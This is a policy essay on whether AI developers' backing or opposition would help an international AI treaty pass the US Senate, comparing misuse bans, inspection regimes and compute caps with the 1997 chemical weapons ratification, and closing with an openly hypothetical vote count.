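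Adding inspections to an AI treaty would revive a dispute from 2001, when the United States rejected a plan for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concerns that the plan might expose companies' secrets and might still miss a determined cheat. Opponents of an AI treaty could raise both concerns. Developers could answer the first, as the CMA did, but senators would want to hear about the second from intelligence officials.

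An inspection treaty would go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical treaty's inspections. Countries would have to declare their data centres, and a global registry would track the supply of computing hardware. Inspectors could then check the declarations against the registry. If the registry showed that a country's buyers had received 100,000 advanced chips but its declared data centres held only 92,000, inspectors would ask where the other 8,000 were.

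A developer that follows safety rules would gain from knowing that its competitors abroad follow them too. Cloud companies have more to fear from a treaty because they run work for other organizations, including banks, hospitals and armed forces. The government might be more reluctant than the companies, as it was during the chemical weapons talks in 1991.

Companies would also get a second chance to weaken the inspections. In 1998, the year after the Senate's vote, Congress passed the law that applied the chemical treaty to American businesses. An AI treaty that sent inspectors into private data centres would probably need a similar law. A developer could therefore endorse the treaty in public and then lobby both houses for exemptions.

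The third design would limit development itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes quotas on chip production, which would act as a cap. The stricter draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would move the vast majority of AI chips, and every linked group of chips above a small size, into monitored facilities. Countries could then confirm that the others had complied, and the chips would be easier to disable if a country kept breaking the agreement. The requirement would affect universities and ordinary companies that have never trained a leading model.

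A developer's view of a cap would depend on where the limit was and who was ahead when it took effect. A leader might accept a limit somewhat above its present models because it would make overtaking harder, which would give a rival reason to oppose the limit. A halt would hurt both, along with the chip makers and builders whose orders depend on ever larger models.

Some developers might still support strict limits because they are afraid of what they are building, as the July 2026 petition suggests. But Altman gave treaty opponents an argument when he told the UN Security Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," according to ABC News. He added that his company did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented this. A senator could fairly ask why a company that can slow down alone needs a treaty. Amodei made the better argument for a treaty when he told the same meeting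 that the risks were bigger than any one company, since a company can't protect people from careless developers just by being careful itself.

### What could replace the trade penalties

In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies would lose trade if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty could create a similar threat by forbidding members to sell advanced chips, the machines that make them or AI services to countries outside the treaty. Most countries would then be under heavy pressure to join, but the United States would be under less, because American companies design most of the chips and build many of the best models.

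Other countries could still put some economic pressure on American companies. American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines, and American developers want customers in Europe and Asia. If those markets admitted only companies from member countries, American developers would have a strong commercial reason to want the Senate's consent. But governments might hesitate to carry out the threat. Taiwan relies on American military support, and a country that shut out American models would deny them to its own businesses. Opponents in the Senate would also call the penalties foreign coercion.

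Trade penalties would pressure the Senate only if the treaty could take effect without the United States, as the chemical treaty could once 65 countries had ratified it. An agreement between the United States and China alone could not take effect until both had joined, so the Senate could reject it without US companies losing any sales. Developers would instead have to argue that rejection left China free to build whatever it wanted. Some senators would find that more alarming than lost exports, but others would conclude that the United States should build faster.

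Treaties can also reward countries for joining. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW supports peaceful uses of chemistry, and they suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications of AI. This might attract poorer countries but lose votes in Washington. In 1997 opponents of the chemical treaty claimed that two of its articles, on helping other members with defence and on chemical trade, would spread chemical weapons. Krepon and colleagues record that 34 senators voted to delete those articles, the minimum needed to block a treaty. Clinton had already accepted a condition that limited American help with defence to medical antidotes.

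### How support can backfire

Opponents accused the chemical industry of caring only about exports. AI developers face the further suspicion that they want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. If a treaty required testing that cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on the tests, while one with sales of $50 million would spend 40 percent. The larger company could gain from the rule even if it thought the tests were necessary.

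Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what form it could take in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Treaty negotiators would also know less than the companies, so they would need the developers' engineers to help write the inspection rules, much as diplomats in the 1980s needed chemists.

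Research on the companies' past lobbying suggests that they have more often sought weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied news coverage of the European Union's AI law and of AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 examples of 27 known patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles, according to The University Network's *Study*. The dominant messages were that regulation stifles innovation and burdens companies with red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, notes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

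If this is the industry's habit, a developer that asks for binding limits is unusual, so its endorsement should be more informative to senators. The evidence is limited, though, because Birhane and colleagues relied on news reports and none of their four cases concerned the US Senate.

People who accuse a company of regulatory capture can also have selfish reasons. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that name for industry interests that make the accusation to oppose regulation. An investor who would lose money under a treaty has as much reason to question Anthropic's motives as Anthropic might have to favour the treaty. Senators can partly avoid the argument about motives by looking at how the treaty would affect small companies. The chemical treaty exempted plants below set levels of production, and an AI treaty could exempt small computing facilities, as long as a cheat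 could not divide a large facility into many small ones.

Distrust could also weaken the developers' technical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article did not disclose. If developers ran their own trial inspections and reported success, critics would have good reason to ask who had checked the results. A government laboratory could run the trials and publish the data, including any secrets its inspectors managed to learn.

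Public anger at AI companies could make their support for a treaty a liability, because some senators may not want voters to see them doing a favour for OpenAI or Google. Developers might help most by answering technical questions in private while retired commanders or churches make the public case. But if journalists discovered that developers were secretly paying for the campaign, that would raise more suspicion than an open endorsement. The companies' unpopularity would also weaken any campaign they ran against a treaty, because a senator could present a yes vote as standing up to them.

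### A divided industry and its election money

Opponents of an AI treaty could probably recruit at least one of the largest firms, whereas opponents of the chemical treaty had only scattered companies and a cautious small-business lobby. If one chief executive told a hearing that inspectors could protect model weights and another said they could not, few senators could judge who was right. They could reasonably decide to wait, which would be enough to block the treaty. Conflicting expert opinion hurt the test ban in 1999, when the directors of the weapons laboratories endorsed it but also voiced doubts.

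No AI association can speak for its industry as the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) could, and Hillier observes that AI firms have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. A split in the industry would matter less if the companies supporting a treaty were the ones inspectors would visit most. Senators could dismiss opposition from an investor more easily than opposition from Google, which both trains models and rents out computing power.

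Money could also help hold a blocking third together. The cryptocurrency industry's main political committee, Fairshake, had raised $193 million for the 2026 elections by the time Hillier wrote. The investors and executives behind Leading the Future could use that network in the same way against a treaty. Suppose a group has $100 million to defeat a treaty that 18 senators already oppose. It needs 16 more, so it can spend $6.25 million on each. Supporters with the same sum would have about $1.5 million for each senator if they had to protect all 67 yes votes. The opponents might not have to spend much of their money, because senators who have seen a colleague lose to an expensive campaign can guess that they might face one too.

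This threat has limits. Only about a third of senators face an election every two years, so many could vote for a treaty and have years to recover before their next race. Supporters can raise money too, as Anthropic's gift to Public First Action shows. Some donors who dislike state AI laws might also accept a treaty that bound China. Heavy spending could itself become a campaign issue, because voters who distrust AI companies may resent a senator who seems to owe their seat to those companies.

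### A hypothetical count for 2027 and 2028

The Senate that sits from January 2027 will have 56 members in the Democratic caucus, including two independents, and 44 Republicans (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Government will be divided for the rest of President Trump's term (Grisales 2026, *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government*), so a Republican president would have to submit the treaty and a Democratic majority leader would schedule the vote. The treaty would need 23 votes from the Democratic caucus even if all 44 Republicans supported it, and 11 Republican votes even if the whole Democratic caucus did.

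The count below is an illustration, not a forecast. Apart from the party totals, all its numbers are invented, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Trump drops his opposition to global rules on AI, signs a treaty that includes China, and sends it to the Senate in time for a vote before January 2029.
- All 100 senators vote, and no seat changes party.
- Twelve members of the Democratic caucus and 18 Republicans are open to persuasion. The other 70 senators vote the same way whatever the developers do.
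- Two thirds of the open senators in each party vote yes if the developers unite behind the treaty, one third if they split, and one sixth if they unite against it.
- Nothing else that could affect the vote, such as concessions or the views of the military, changes with the developers' position.

Trump's change of mind is the hardest of these to imagine, and without it the Senate would have no treaty to vote on. It would also make the treaty easier to pass, because Republicans would trust a deal with China more if it came from a president who had scorned such deals, though some Democrats might not want to give him a success. Thirty is a generous estimate of how many senators would be open to persuasion, but three days before the 1997 vote the White House counted 33 Republicans who were only leaning or undecided.

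In the table, D stands for the Democratic caucus and R for Republicans. The last three columns show total yes votes, and the treaty needs 67.

| Treaty | Firm yes | Firm no | Developers united for | Developers split | Developers united against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse ban | 42 D, 20 R | 2 D, 6 R | 82 | 72 | 67 |
| Inspection treaty | 38 D, 14 R | 6 D, 12 R | 72 | 62 | 57 |
| Cap or halt | 34 D, 6 R | 10 D, 20 R | 60 | 50 | 45 |

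Each total comes from adding the firm yes votes, F, to the share p of the 30 open senators who vote yes:

Y = F + 30p

On these numbers, the developers decide the outcome of only the inspection treaty, which starts with 52 firm votes and needs half of the open senators. The misuse ban would pass even if the whole industry opposed it, but with no votes to spare. The cap would fail even with the whole industry's support, because it would need 27 of the 30 open senators. The industry is also very unlikely to unite behind a cap.

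The inspection treaty would also be vulnerable to a backlash. With the developers united behind it, it has 72 votes, five more than it needs, and 46 of them come from the Democratic caucus. It would fail if six of those 46 senators decided that a treaty so popular with large AI companies must be bad.

The developers would matter less if fewer senators were open to persuasion, as the research on senators' voting records suggests. If only ten were open, and the other twenty split evenly between the two firm camps, the inspection treaty would start with 62 firm votes and need five of the ten. It would still pass with the industry's united support and fail if the industry split, but united support would bring only about five more votes than united opposition, down from fifteen.
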